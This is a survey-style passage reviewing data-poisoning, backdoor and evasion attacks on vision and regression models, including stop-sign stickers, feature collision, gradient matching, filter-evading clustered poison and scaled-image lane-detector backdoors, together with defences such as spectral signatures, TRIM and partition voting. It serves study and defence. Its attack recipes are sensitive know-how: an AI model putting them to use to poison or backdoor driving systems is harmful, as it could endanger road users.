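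### Stickers that fool an untampered network

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) also used stickers to make a classifier read stop signs as speed limit signs. The photographs look much like those in *BadNets*, but this was an evasion attack, which left the training data unaltered.

Gu and colleagues could pick almost any sticker because they trained the network to respond to it. Eykholt and colleagues did not alter the network, so they had to calculate which black and white patches would mislead it. Their method searched for a pattern that a printer could reproduce and that worked across many photographs of the sign, taken from different distances and angles. They also needed full access to the network. A developer can avoid a planted backdoor by training a network from scratch on clean data, but that network may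 still be open to evasion.

They tested the stickers on a classifier of 17 kinds of US sign. The best design made the classifier label the sign "speed limit 45" every time from 15 fixed positions. They then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour, and the classifier misread 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames.

The researchers cropped each image around the sign by hand, but a car has to find the sign first. With looser, partly random cropping, the success rate fell to about 70 per cent. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites work in which the same stickers failed to fool the leading object detectors, which find signs without manual cropping. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method could fool these detectors.

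Press coverage blurred these limits. SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self driving cars, researchers report* reported that the researchers had tricked self-driving cars. Fortune's *Researchers show how simple stickers could trick self driving cars* (2017) had a similar headline but explained that the researchers had trained their own classifier and had not tested any commercial system. Readers who see only the photographs could easily mistake one sticker attack for the other.

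### One poisoned dog

Anyone inspecting the training photographs in *BadNets* would find stop signs labelled as speed limits. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) avoided such mislabelling by using feature collision in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their attack also needs no trigger, but it causes an error on only one chosen image.

Suppose the attacker wants a network to mistake one particular photograph of a fish for a dog. The attacker starts with a photograph of a dog and searches for an altered version, x, that makes this sum as small as possible:

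‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the fish, b is the original dog, and f turns an image into its features. The first term is small when x has features similar to the fish's, and the second is small when x still looks like the dog to a person. The weight β sets the balance between the two. A network trained to classify x as a dog then tends to classify the fish as a dog too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on a pretrained network, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target image and a single poisoned image among 1,801 training images. The attack succeeded in every trial, and accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5 per cent.

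Conditions were unusually good for the attacker because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images, so it could fit every image perfectly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues caution that a perfect success rate is not generally possible.

When the researchers let all the layers of a smaller network change, a single poisoned image no longer worked. Training changed the early layers so that the poisoned image's features stopped resembling the target's. To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into 50 different images. The network then classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60 per cent of the time. This second test was still fine-tuning, because the network started from pretrained weights.

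### Matching the direction of training

Feature collision depends on features that hardly change during training. A network trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so the attacker cannot know what its features will be. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) worked with the training steps instead.

Each training example moves the network's parameters in a direction given by its gradient. Inserting the target image with a false label would move them towards the attacker's desired mistake, but a checker would see the label. Geiping and colleagues therefore make small changes to correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in the same direction as that of the falsely labelled target.

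In a network with only two parameters, learning the false label might move them by (3, 4). One poisoned image pushes them by (5, 1) and another by (1, 7). Neither matches the intended direction alone, but together they push by (6, 8), which is in the same direction as (3, 4). The attacker measures the match by the cosine of the angle between the combined push and the intended one, which is 1 when they line up. In a real network the match has to hold roughly throughout training, although the attacker computes it on just one finished network.

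The method worked on networks trained from scratch. It succeeded in 90 per cent of trials on an 18-layer network with 1 per cent of the training images poisoned in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Feature collision succeeded in about 1 per cent of trials under the same conditions. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, poisoning one image in 2,000 gave the method a success rate of 80 per cent.

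Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without showing the customer how. The false label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them. This test was more realistic because the attacker did not know the network, but it covered only one target.

### How the training method changed the results

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, ran the published attacks under common rules. Success rates fell sharply.

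| Attack | Study | How the network learned | Poisoned images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Shafahi and colleagues | Last layer retrained | 1 of 1,801 | 100% |
| Feature collision | Shafahi and colleagues | All layers fine-tuned | 50 | about 60% |
| Feature collision | Schwarzschild and colleagues | Last layer retrained | 25 of 2,500 | 22% |
| Feature collision | Schwarzschild and colleagues | From scratch | 500 of 50,000 | 1.3% |
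| Gradient matching | Geiping and colleagues | From scratch | 500 of 50,000 | 90% |
| Gradient matching | Schwarzschild and colleagues | From scratch | 500 of 50,000 | 26% |

Feature collision succeeded 22 per cent of the time when the attacker knew the victim's pretrained network, and 7 per cent when the victim used a different one. Gradient matching did worse than in its own paper partly because the benchmark allowed changes to each pixel only half as large. The benchmark also averaged the results over three kinds of network, and poison designed on one kind transferred poorly to another.

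Some of the original "clean-label" images were visibly distorted. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat image that feature collision had made unrecognizable, which a human checker would surely have questioned.

These attacks also depend heavily on the exact target image. In one test, mirroring the target cut the success rate of feature collision from 92 to 7 per cent. A car approaching a stop sign gets a different image in every frame, so an attacker who can make the classifier misread only one frame gains little. A backdoor suits a road sign better, but the two clean-label backdoors in the benchmark succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time on networks trained from scratch. None of these clean-label experiments used road signs. The strong results on signs come from *BadNets*, where the labels were visibly wrong.

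### From a sign classifier to a car

A car photographs a sign repeatedly as it approaches, so the same attack success rate can have very different effects depending on how the car combines its readings. Suppose a backdoored network misreads a stop sign with the trigger in 90 per cent of frames, and the car takes ten frames. If the errors are independent and the car follows the majority reading, it gets the sign wrong 99.8 per cent of the time. If one correct reading is enough for it to register the stop sign, it misses the sign only when all ten readings are wrong, which happens 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Errors in neighbouring frames probably tend to occur together, which would raise the second figure.

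Commercial systems often resemble the second car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that they commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car passes it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system might detect it. The memory could make it easier to get a false sign to appear, since a brief misreading may persist. A backdoor that turns a stop sign into a speed limit is meant to hide the real sign and make a false one appear, so the car could end up with two contradictory signs in memory.

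Stickers can fool real sign readers. UC Irvine (2025) announced that its researchers had made the sign recognition in autonomously driven vehicles miss real signs and report ones that weren't there. This was another evasion attack, and it does not show how well a backdoor would work in a commercial system.

Neither Gu's group nor Eykholt's tested a complete car. A car's map could show a stop sign at the junction, though not a temporary one at roadworks. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, cannot read the words on a sign, but they might detect crossing traffic in time for the car to brake. How much protection this gives depends on which source the car's software prioritizes when they conflict. Later researchers attacked lane detection and path prediction, which more directly affect where a car goes.

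### Missing pedestrians in the Udacity data

Clean-label attacks are designed to get past people who check the labels. In February 2020 the computer vision company Roboflow checked all 15,000 images in a public driving dataset from Udacity, an online education company. Roboflow's *Self driving car dataset missing pedestrians* (2020) reported problems in 4,986 of them, or 33 per cent. Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no label. Some labels marked objects that did not exist, and 217 images had no labels even though they showed cars, people or street lights.

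Roboflow did not suggest that anyone had tampered with the data. The company made the count itself, and it makes computer-vision tools, so it had an interest in drawing attention to bad labels. But anyone can see errors of the kind it describes. According to Roboflow, thousands of students were using the dataset to build an open-source self-driving car, and the project page had 5,100 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks. Some pedestrians were already unlabeled, so an attacker who deleted the labels from a few dozen more would have had little need for a clean-label method.

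*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, 2024) also reports label errors in the test data of BDD100K and KITTI, two datasets widely used in driving research. Errors in test data distort the score a developer would use to judge whether a model is safe.

Roboflow released a corrected version with 97,942 labels, which it described in *Udacity Self Driving Car Dataset* (2020). By then, users had made about 1,800 copies of the original project. Those copies keep the original labels unless their owners replace the files, and a developer who gets the images from a copy may not know which version of the labels it contains.

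## Filtering, certified guarantees and repair, 2017 to 2026

A developer who doesn't know where a dataset came from can still search it for signs of tampering, train the model in a way that limits the harm any one example can do, or try to repair the model after it goes wrong. But most of these methods need something that a developer with laundered data may not have, such as the original examples, a small set of trusted examples, or a good estimate of how much of the data is poisoned.

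### Filters that discard unusual points

Data sanitization removes suspicious examples before training. It assumes that effective poison should look different from clean data, because identical poison would hardly change the model. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters based on this assumption. Each filter scored every example for how unusual it was and discarded the highest-scoring 5 per cent of each class.

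Two of the filters measure how far an example lies from the average of its class. One measures the distance in every direction, and the other only along the line between the two class averages. A loss filter trains a model on all the data and discards the examples the model fits worst. A variance filter works like the PCA network monitor and discards examples that lie far outside the main directions of variation. A nearest-neighbour filter discards examples whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. All five need the individual examples, so someone who has downloaded a finished model can't use them.

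In the toy classifier, whose two classes average 2 and 8, the nearest-neighbour filter fails to catch the ten false points at 15 because each has nine others in the same place. A filter that measures distance from the class average ranks them as the most suspicious points in the class.

The same filter does badly against the 27 points at 4.9, which raise the class average to 2.62. If the genuine points have a standard deviation of 1, discarding the most distant 5 per cent of the class removes six points, about five of them genuine points from the low end and only one of them poison. Without those low points, the class average rises to about 2.7. The boundary moves from 5.31 to about 5.35, so the filter slightly helps the attacker.

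### Poison that gets past all five filters

Koh and colleagues designed attacks to evade all five filters at once. The nearest-neighbour, loss and variance filters are sensitive to small groups of points, so the attacker places the poison in tight clusters, where each poisoned point has close neighbours. The model behind the loss filter is more likely to fit a cluster than a single stray point, because fitting one point in the cluster fits them all. A cluster can also shift one of the data's main directions of variation towards itself, so that the variance filter treats that direction as normal.

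Clustering the poisoned points does not get them past the two filters that use class averages, because a few per cent of poison can't move an average very far. For these filters, the attacker works out how far a point can be from the average without being removed, then searches for the most harmful points within that limit.

Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct poisoned points, one in each class, are enough for an attacker even under these two constraints. The proof covers two common linear classifiers and assumes a fixed set of permitted points. Copies of the two points can produce any model that the same number of scattered points could. The attacker can add a little random noise to each copy in case the developer deletes exact duplicates.

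The attacker can also solve the nested optimisation problem more quickly by first choosing a bad model and then calculating the poisoned data that would make the developer's training produce it. In one comparison, this method took 27 seconds to reach an error rate of 17 per cent, while a gradient search took 286 minutes.

With 3 per cent poison, the attacks raised the test error from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron spam dataset and from 12 to 29 per cent on a set of IMDB film reviews. Three per cent is about 124 messages for Enron's 4,137 training messages and 750 reviews for IMDB's 25,000. The researchers ran each filter separately and counted only the damage that remained under the most effective one. None of the older attacks they tried could evade the filters.

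The attacks worked less well on images. They raised error from 1 to 8 per cent in a task that separated dogs from fish, and hardly raised it in one that separated handwritten 1s from 7s. For the digits, earlier work had already proved that no attack with so little poison could do much damage against the two average-based filters together. How well a filter protects a model therefore depends heavily on the data, and filters seem to work particularly badly on word counts.

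The attacker in these experiments also had unusual advantages, including access to the clean training data, the test data and the developer's training method. Koh and colleagues defend this as a sensible worst case. A person might also have spotted some of the poison, because word counts that pass every filter may not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

Filters like these are better suited to accidental errors, which usually arise independently of one another. An attacker coordinates the poisoned points so that they make each other look normal.

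### Traces of a backdoor in a network's features

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for poison in the features of a trained network instead of the raw images. A backdoored network has learned to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the attacker's label, so its features tend to exaggerate the trigger. Poisoned and clean images with the same label may then form two separate groups in these features, even if they don't in the raw pixels.

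The developer first trains a network on all the data, poison included. For each label, the method averages the features of the images and finds v, the direction in which the features vary most around that average. Each image gets a score:

score = ((image's features − average features) · v)²

The dot product measures how far the image lies from the average along v. The developer removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch.

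The test used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. In one example, the attacker added a single grey pixel to pictures of planes and labelled them as birds. With as few as 250 poisoned images, the network gave the attacker's label to roughly 90 per cent of test images with the trigger, while clean accuracy stayed at 92 to 93 per cent. The method often removed every poisoned image, and after retraining, the error rate on images with the trigger was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same calculation on raw pixels did not work.

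Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

σ is an upper limit on the spread within each group, and ε is the poisoned share of the images with that label. The averages need to be about 11σ apart when the poisoned share is 5 per cent, 24σ apart at 1 per cent and 77σ apart at 0.1 per cent. The method may work at smaller distances, but an attacker who needs only a handful of images is much harder to catch this way.

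The developer also has to estimate the maximum number of poisoned images. The method then removes one and a half times that number from every class, because the developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With an estimate of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, at least 3,500 of them clean. If the estimate is too low, some poisoned images remain.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of features in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. Their method divides the images of each class into two clusters and treats a cluster as suspect if it is much smaller than the other. It needs the training data but no trusted examples. Because the method produces two clusters even from clean data, the developer has to decide whether the smaller one contains poisoned images or rare but genuine ones, such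 as road signs photographed at night.

Both methods rely on the poison forming a distinct group. Severi and colleagues' malware backdoor was hard to filter out because its trigger used values that many harmless programs already had. Shafahi and colleagues' attack, which made a network mistake a bird for a dog, poses a different difficulty because it had no trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

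A developer who has a trained network but not its training data can look for the trigger in the network. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for doing this. For each label, the method searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign that label to any image containing it.

A pattern that made a clean sign classifier label every sign as a speed limit would probably have to cover much of the sign, but a square the size of a Post-it note was enough in the network that Gu and colleagues backdoored. A label that needs a far smaller pattern than the others is therefore a likely backdoor target. The developer can then add the reconstructed pattern to clean images and retrain the network to label them correctly.

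This method suits laundered data well because it needs only the network and a modest set of clean, correctly labelled images. But it searches for one small pattern that works on nearly every input. It can therefore miss a large trigger, whose size doesn't stand out, or a backdoor like Jigsaw Puzzle, which protects a single malware family and may have no short pattern that works on other malware. A malware classifier with only two labels also gives the developer very little to compare. If one label needs a smaller pattern than the other, the cause could be a backdoor, or the classifier could just be easier to fool in that direction.

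### Refitting on the records with the smallest errors

Some models predict a number, such as next month's burglaries in a district, instead of a label. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) introduced a defence called TRIM for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. If the developer believes that p of the N records are poisoned, TRIM looks for the N − p records that a single model fits best.

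Testing every possible subset would take far too long, so TRIM starts with a random one and fits a model to it. It then measures the model's error on each of the N records and refits the model to the N − p records with the smallest errors. It repeats the last two steps until the result no longer improves.

Suppose a model predicts a single number for seven readings, of which five are genuine (9, 10, 10, 10 and 11) and two are false (both 20). TRIM starts with an unlucky subset, 9, 10, 11, 20 and 20, and fits the model to its average, 14. The false readings are 6 away from 14 and the genuine ones are at most 5 away, so TRIM keeps the five genuine readings and refits the model to their average, 10.

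The researchers tested TRIM on warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with poison rates from 4 to 20 per cent. (Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose varies greatly between patients.) Without a defence, the strongest attack multiplied the mean squared error by up to 156. At the highest poison rate, the median change in the predicted warfarin dose was 139 per cent for one type of model. With TRIM, the error was at most 1 per cent higher than the unpoisoned model's.

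The other defences did much worse. In one test on house prices, Huber regression, a standard method that gives large errors less weight, produced more than three times the error of the undefended model. Reject On Negative Impact, the test designed for spam filters, produced 18 per cent more error than the undefended model. Jagielski and colleagues explain that these methods look for outliers or for single points with a large effect, whereas their attack used many points that resembled genuine ones.

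TRIM also comes with a guarantee. Let α be the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. If TRIM finds the best possible subset, then for ordinary linear regression there is a group containing a share 1 − α of the clean records for which

error of TRIM's model ≤ 1/(1 − α) × error of the clean model

At α = 0.2, the error on that group is at most 1.25 times what it would be without poison. The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because TRIM may not find the best subset.

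The guarantee also leaves out a share α of the clean records. With 1,000 clean records and 50 poisoned ones, it covers 950 of the clean ones. If one district has only 40 records, all of them could be among the 50 it leaves out, and the forecast for that district could be badly wrong. This is consistent with TRIM's uneven results on face photographs. TRIM defends well against a general rise in error, but it may not stop an attacker who wants to mislead the police about one neighbourhood.

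### Guessing how much poison there is

TRIM requires the number of poisoned records as an input, and Jagielski and colleagues gave it the correct number. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4 per cent and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0 to 10 per cent. Error rose when the assumed rate was too low, which leaves poisoned records in the data, and when it was too high, which removes genuine records that may contain information found nowhere else.

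They proposed a version called iTrim, which tries a series of guesses to find the best one. They tested it on 26 datasets and concluded that it effectively mitigates the attacks they considered.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a defence called Proda in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*. It draws many random groups of records and looks for the groups that a model fits best, assuming that at least one contains no poison. If a fifth of the records are poisoned, a random group of ten has about an 11 per cent chance of being clean (0.8¹⁰). With 50 groups, the chance that at least one is clean is 99.7 per cent.

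Wen and colleagues report that Proda reduces error more than TRIM does, and that TRIM's running time could grow exponentially in the worst case. That seems unlikely to be a problem in practice, since Jagielski and colleagues' version finished within a few dozen rounds and took about 0.02 seconds on the house price data.

The results for Huber regression show how much a defence's performance depends on the attack. It failed badly on the house prices, but in a test by Müller and colleagues, 2 per cent poison raised its average error on warfarin doses only from 8.40 to 8.46. The error of ridge regression, another standard method, rose from 8.49 to 10.99 without any defence. The two studies used different attacks and amounts of poison, so neither result settles whether Huber regression is safe. *De-Pois* (2021) argues more generally that existing defences are specific to particular attacks, because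 each relies on one signal, such as the training loss or the distance to the nearest neighbours.

The warfarin data came from 59 contributors, so an average contributor supplied 1.7 per cent of it, nearly enough for the 2 per cent attack. If the records named their contributors, a developer could refit the model 59 times, leaving out one contributor each time, and see whose data changed the doses without having to guess the poison rate. This check is impossible once someone has merged the records into a file without names.

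### Voting among separately trained models

A certified defence comes with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained such a proof by dividing the training data into separate parts, training one model on each part, and letting the models vote on every new input.

Suppose 50 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, classify a photograph, and 36 vote for "stop" and 14 for "speed limit". Each training example belongs to only one part, so an attacker who inserts one example can change only one model's vote. In the worst case, that model switches from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 22 votes by two. After ten such insertions, each in a different part, "stop" still wins by 26 to 24, but an eleventh could produce a tie.

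Levine and Feizi number the classes and break ties in favour of the lower number. The number of changes that cannot alter the result is therefore

(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

n₁ is the number of votes for the winner and n₂ the number for the runner-up. The value of t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In the example, the result is 10 or 11, depending on which sign has the lower number. If the 14 dissenting votes had split evenly between two other signs, the guarantee would have risen to 14.

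An insertion or a deletion counts as one change. Altering a photograph counts as two, because it removes the original from one part and may add the new version to another. A guarantee against ten changes therefore covers only five altered photographs.

The proof requires each example's own content to determine which part it joins. In the image experiments, the sum of an image's pixel values determined its part. If the developer assigned examples by their position in the file, inserting one at the top could move every later example to a different part and change all 50 models. Training must also be repeatable, so the developer fixes the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training.

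This defence works without recognising the poison. The developer needs the training data, but no trusted examples and no estimate of the poison rate. The proof assumes that one bad example can completely control a model, so the guarantee holds however subtle or strange the poison is. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the vote is on the photograph with the trigger. It does not cover evasion, because a sticker could fool most of the 50 models even if all the training data were clean.

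### The cost of the guarantee

Each model is trained on only a small fraction of the data, so it is less accurate, though voting recovers some of the lost accuracy. Using more models allows a larger guarantee, but only if they are good enough to agree with one another. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

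| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
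| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The loss of accuracy is severe for anything harder than handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues' single network, which was of a different type, classified 92 to 93 per cent of images correctly. A voting system that misreads about one traffic sign in ten would be hard to justify in a car, whatever guarantee it offers against poisoning. Moving from 50 to 100 models makes both figures for traffic signs worse, because there are 43 kinds of sign and each model is then trained on only about nine examples of each.

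The guarantee is most useful against an attacker who can add only a few examples. Twenty changes among 39,209 photographs is about 0.05 per cent. Geiping and colleagues altered 500 CIFAR-10 images in their gradient-matching attack, which counts as up to 1,000 changes, over a hundred times the certified number. But the five copied apps in Lan and colleagues' targeted attack would fall within a guarantee of 20 if voting worked as well on apps as on road signs.

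Half of the test images have a smaller guarantee or none, and an attacker who can choose the target would pick one of those. An attack on an image with no guarantee could still fail, because one poisoned example seldom gives an attacker full control of a model in practice.

Levine and Feizi got much better results when the attacker could change only labels. Each model can then learn features from all the images, without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 400 models, the vote reached 95.8 per cent accuracy on traffic signs and certified half of the test images against 176 flipped labels. This version would suit a company that took its own photographs and hired outsiders to label them. It would not protect against Gu and colleagues' attack, which added new images with stickers.

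Reliable provenance could make the guarantee much stronger. A developer could put everything from one supplier into the same part of the training data, so that a dishonest supplier could change only one vote, even with thousands of poisoned examples. The guarantee would then hold up to a certain number of dishonest suppliers instead of a certain number of poisoned examples. It would fail if an attacker could falsify the source field or pose as many suppliers.

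### Tracing and removing the poison

A developer may discover poison only when a model makes a suspicious mistake. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for tracing such a mistake back to the training examples that caused it. The method divides the training data into clusters and tests how the model's tendency to make the mistake changes when it forgets each cluster. It rules out the clusters that did not contribute, divides the rest more finely, and repeats until only the responsible examples remain.

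This method requires the model, the full training set and the input that went wrong. A malware analyst will often have that input, because the malicious file is still on the victim's computer, but a police department may never learn that a forecast was wrong. The method also identifies only the examples, but not who supplied them.

Once the developer knows which examples are bad, the reliable remedy is to delete them and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which adjusts an existing model to behave as if it had never seen certain examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models, and found that the methods did not reliably remove the effects of the poison. A developer who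 uses unlearning should therefore retest the model on the inputs that went wrong, rather than assume it has been repaired.

Partition voting makes exact removal faster. Each example influences only one model, so the developer can delete a bad photograph and retrain that model alone. Levine and Feizi's traffic-sign models took about 2.6 minutes each to train on one graphics processor, compared with more than two hours for all 50. If the attacker has spread poison across all 50 parts, the developer has to retrain every model.

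## Lane detectors, trajectory predictors and driving language models, 2022 to 2026

A car that misreads a stop sign may still brake because its map shows the junction. Lane detection errors can affect steering more directly, because a lane-keeping system follows the lines that a network finds in the camera image. From 2022, researchers planted backdoors in lane detectors and in networks that forecast traffic, find objects with lidar or choose driving actions.

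### Two traffic cones on a bend

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) used a backdoor to make lane detectors report a bend in the wrong direction. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones close together beside the lane, one upright and one fallen. Cones look natural on a road, but the researchers did not find this arrangement in the common traffic datasets they inspected, so the backdoor should seldom activate by accident.

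In the first version of the attack, the researchers inserted the cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public lane dataset, and redrew the lane lines to lead into the next lane. A lane detector outputs lines instead of a class, so they measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction implied by the predicted lines. The table gives the average angle on 50 test images with cones.

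| Lane detector | No poison | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Twenty images, 0.6 per cent of the training set, did nearly as much damage as 100. The angle hardly changed on images without cones. A car that held a course 23 degrees off would end up about 3.9 metres to the side after travelling 10 metres, more than the width of most lanes.

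The paper also claims a success rate of about 96 per cent, but Han and colleagues themselves argue that such rates can mislead in lane detection, because two attacks with the same rate may push a car off course by very different amounts.

### A photograph that changes when it shrinks

Anyone who looked at those training images would see lines running the wrong way. The second version of the attack hides this by exploiting the routine shrinking of photographs to a standard size before training. The shrinking method may give some pixels much more weight than others. In the simplest case, the program keeps only one pixel from every block of 16, so an attacker who changes about 6 per cent of the photograph controls the whole small image.

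Han and colleagues started with a photograph of a right-hand bend, a, and a small image of a left-hand bend with the cones, b. They searched for an altered photograph x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖x − a‖ + ‖shrink(x) − b‖

The first term keeps the full-size photograph looking like a right-hand bend, and the second makes it look like the left-hand bend when it is shrunk. A labeller sees the full-size photograph and correctly draws lines that curve right. The network then trains on the shrunken image, which shows a left-hand bend with cones, paired with lines that curve right. It learns to reverse the direction of the bend when the cones are present.

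This version used 100 left-turn and 100 right-turn images, and the average error was between 21 and 35 degrees. The attacker has to know which method the developer uses to shrink images, but few methods are common. Of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues examined, 20 used one of two methods from two software libraries, so an attacker could make poisoned images for each combination of method and library.

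Two defences failed in tests. Pruning, which deletes rarely active neurons, damaged the detector before it removed the backdoor, and a filter meant to undo the pixel changes did not remove the cones. Neural Cleanse does not apply because it compares the triggers needed for different classes, and the detector does not sort images into classes.

A simpler check is to look at the shrunken images. Han and colleagues consider this impractical because shrinking usually happens inside the training program, but a developer could save a sample of the shrunken images. If 100 of 3,626 images were poisoned, a random sample of 200 would contain five or six of them on average.

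### Tests on vehicles

Han and colleagues also ran the attack on a small unmanned vehicle and a Baidu Apollo development vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one test, the unmanned vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. This is unusually direct evidence, because the false prediction changed how a real vehicle steered. But the paper presents these tests in pictures and videos without reporting the number of runs, so they show that the attack can work but not how often.

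Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, report that earlier backdoor attacks on lane detectors had limited effect when the viewpoint, weather or light changed. They replaced the fixed trigger with shapeless patches that resemble mud on the road or the lens, and raised the attack success rate by 25 per cent on average. But real mud might also activate the backdoor, and a detector that failed whenever the lens was dirty would probably attract attention.

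### False forecasts of other cars

A self-driving car also has to forecast where nearby vehicles will go. A trajectory predictor uses their recent positions and a map to produce likely paths. Its training labels are the paths the vehicles then took, so nobody has to draw them by hand.

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) used a braking car as the trigger. The attacker's car brakes to a stop within two seconds at a set position near another vehicle. The poisoned model then predicts that the other vehicle will brake or turn right, even when the attacker's car is behind it and should have little influence on it.

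The researchers altered 5 per cent of the 32,186 training examples in nuScenes, a public set of recordings from cars in Boston and Singapore. They measured error as the average distance between the vehicle's predicted and actual paths. With the trigger present, the error rose from 3.5 to 6.7 metres when the false prediction was braking, and to 4.6 metres when it was a turn. On ordinary traffic, the error rose by less than a metre, though even a half-metre rise from 3.5 would be noticeable.

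Simpler triggers worked badly. When the trigger was only a car's position, the model learned from contradictory examples, because many unpoisoned examples had a car in the same position without the false response. Braking at a random position also worked badly as a trigger. With 30 per cent poisoned data, it raised the error on ordinary traffic to more than 5 metres, which a developer would probably investigate.

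Messaoud and colleagues used recorded traffic, so they measured false forecasts but not how a car would respond to them. A car might brake hard for a vehicle forecast to cut in, or ignore the forecast because the vehicle was still holding its lane.

The researchers also tested defences. False turns often leave the road, so poisoning a tenth of the data with them raised the share of off-road paths from 5 to 9 per cent. False braking did not have this effect, because the vehicle stays in its lane. The researchers then grouped similar paths so that a person could inspect a few from each group. When 5 per cent of the data was poisoned, inspecting fewer than 200 paths gave a 99 per cent chance of finding a false one. A random sample may work as well, since 90 paths would include at least one false path 99 per cent of the time (0.95⁹⁰ is about 1 per cent). Recognising a false path is harder than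 sampling one, because braking is common in normal driving.

In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) designed poison that would also get past the road check. They altered the map as well as the path, bending the lanes until the false path appeared to follow the road. They found suitable bends with gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues applied to photographs. A developer could detect the altered map by comparing it with another map of the same place, but only if the example still includes its location.

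### Cars and pedestrians that lidar misses

Lidar produces a cloud of points, one for each reflection of its laser, and a detector draws boxes around the clusters it identifies as cars or people. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) made these boxes shrink or disappear. Their trigger was a coated plate on a car's rear window, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. The matt, highly reflective coating returns some laser light to the sensor from almost any angle, whereas a shiny surface mostly reflects it away.

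The researchers poisoned 15 per cent of the training frames in the KITTI driving dataset and altered the bounding boxes to match. They then attached the real plate to a car and made about 500 recordings with a camera and a lidar sensor, at various distances and angles. The attack scored 90 to 94 per cent on three detectors, measured by how much the boxes shrank. Older attacks, adapted to the same plate, scored 34 to 50 per cent.

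These are strong physical results, but a poison rate of 15 per cent is above the 10 per cent that Cinà and colleagues call small. The attacker would have to alter about 557 frames and their labels. Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, changed only 16 of 3,260 training frames and left every label correct. To each of the 16, they added a computed cluster of points on a car, which the detector learned to treat as a sign of a car. When they added the same cluster to pedestrians and cyclists in test frames, the detector reported 73 per cent of them as cars and missed another 26 per cent.

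In the same study, a random ball of points used in the same way made the detector report 42 per cent as cars and miss the rest. Much of the disruption may therefore come from adding a thousand points to a person, whatever their pattern. Testing the cluster on an unpoisoned detector would separate that effect from the backdoor. The poisoned detector's score on clean data also fell from 63.6 to 57.5, which its developer could notice.

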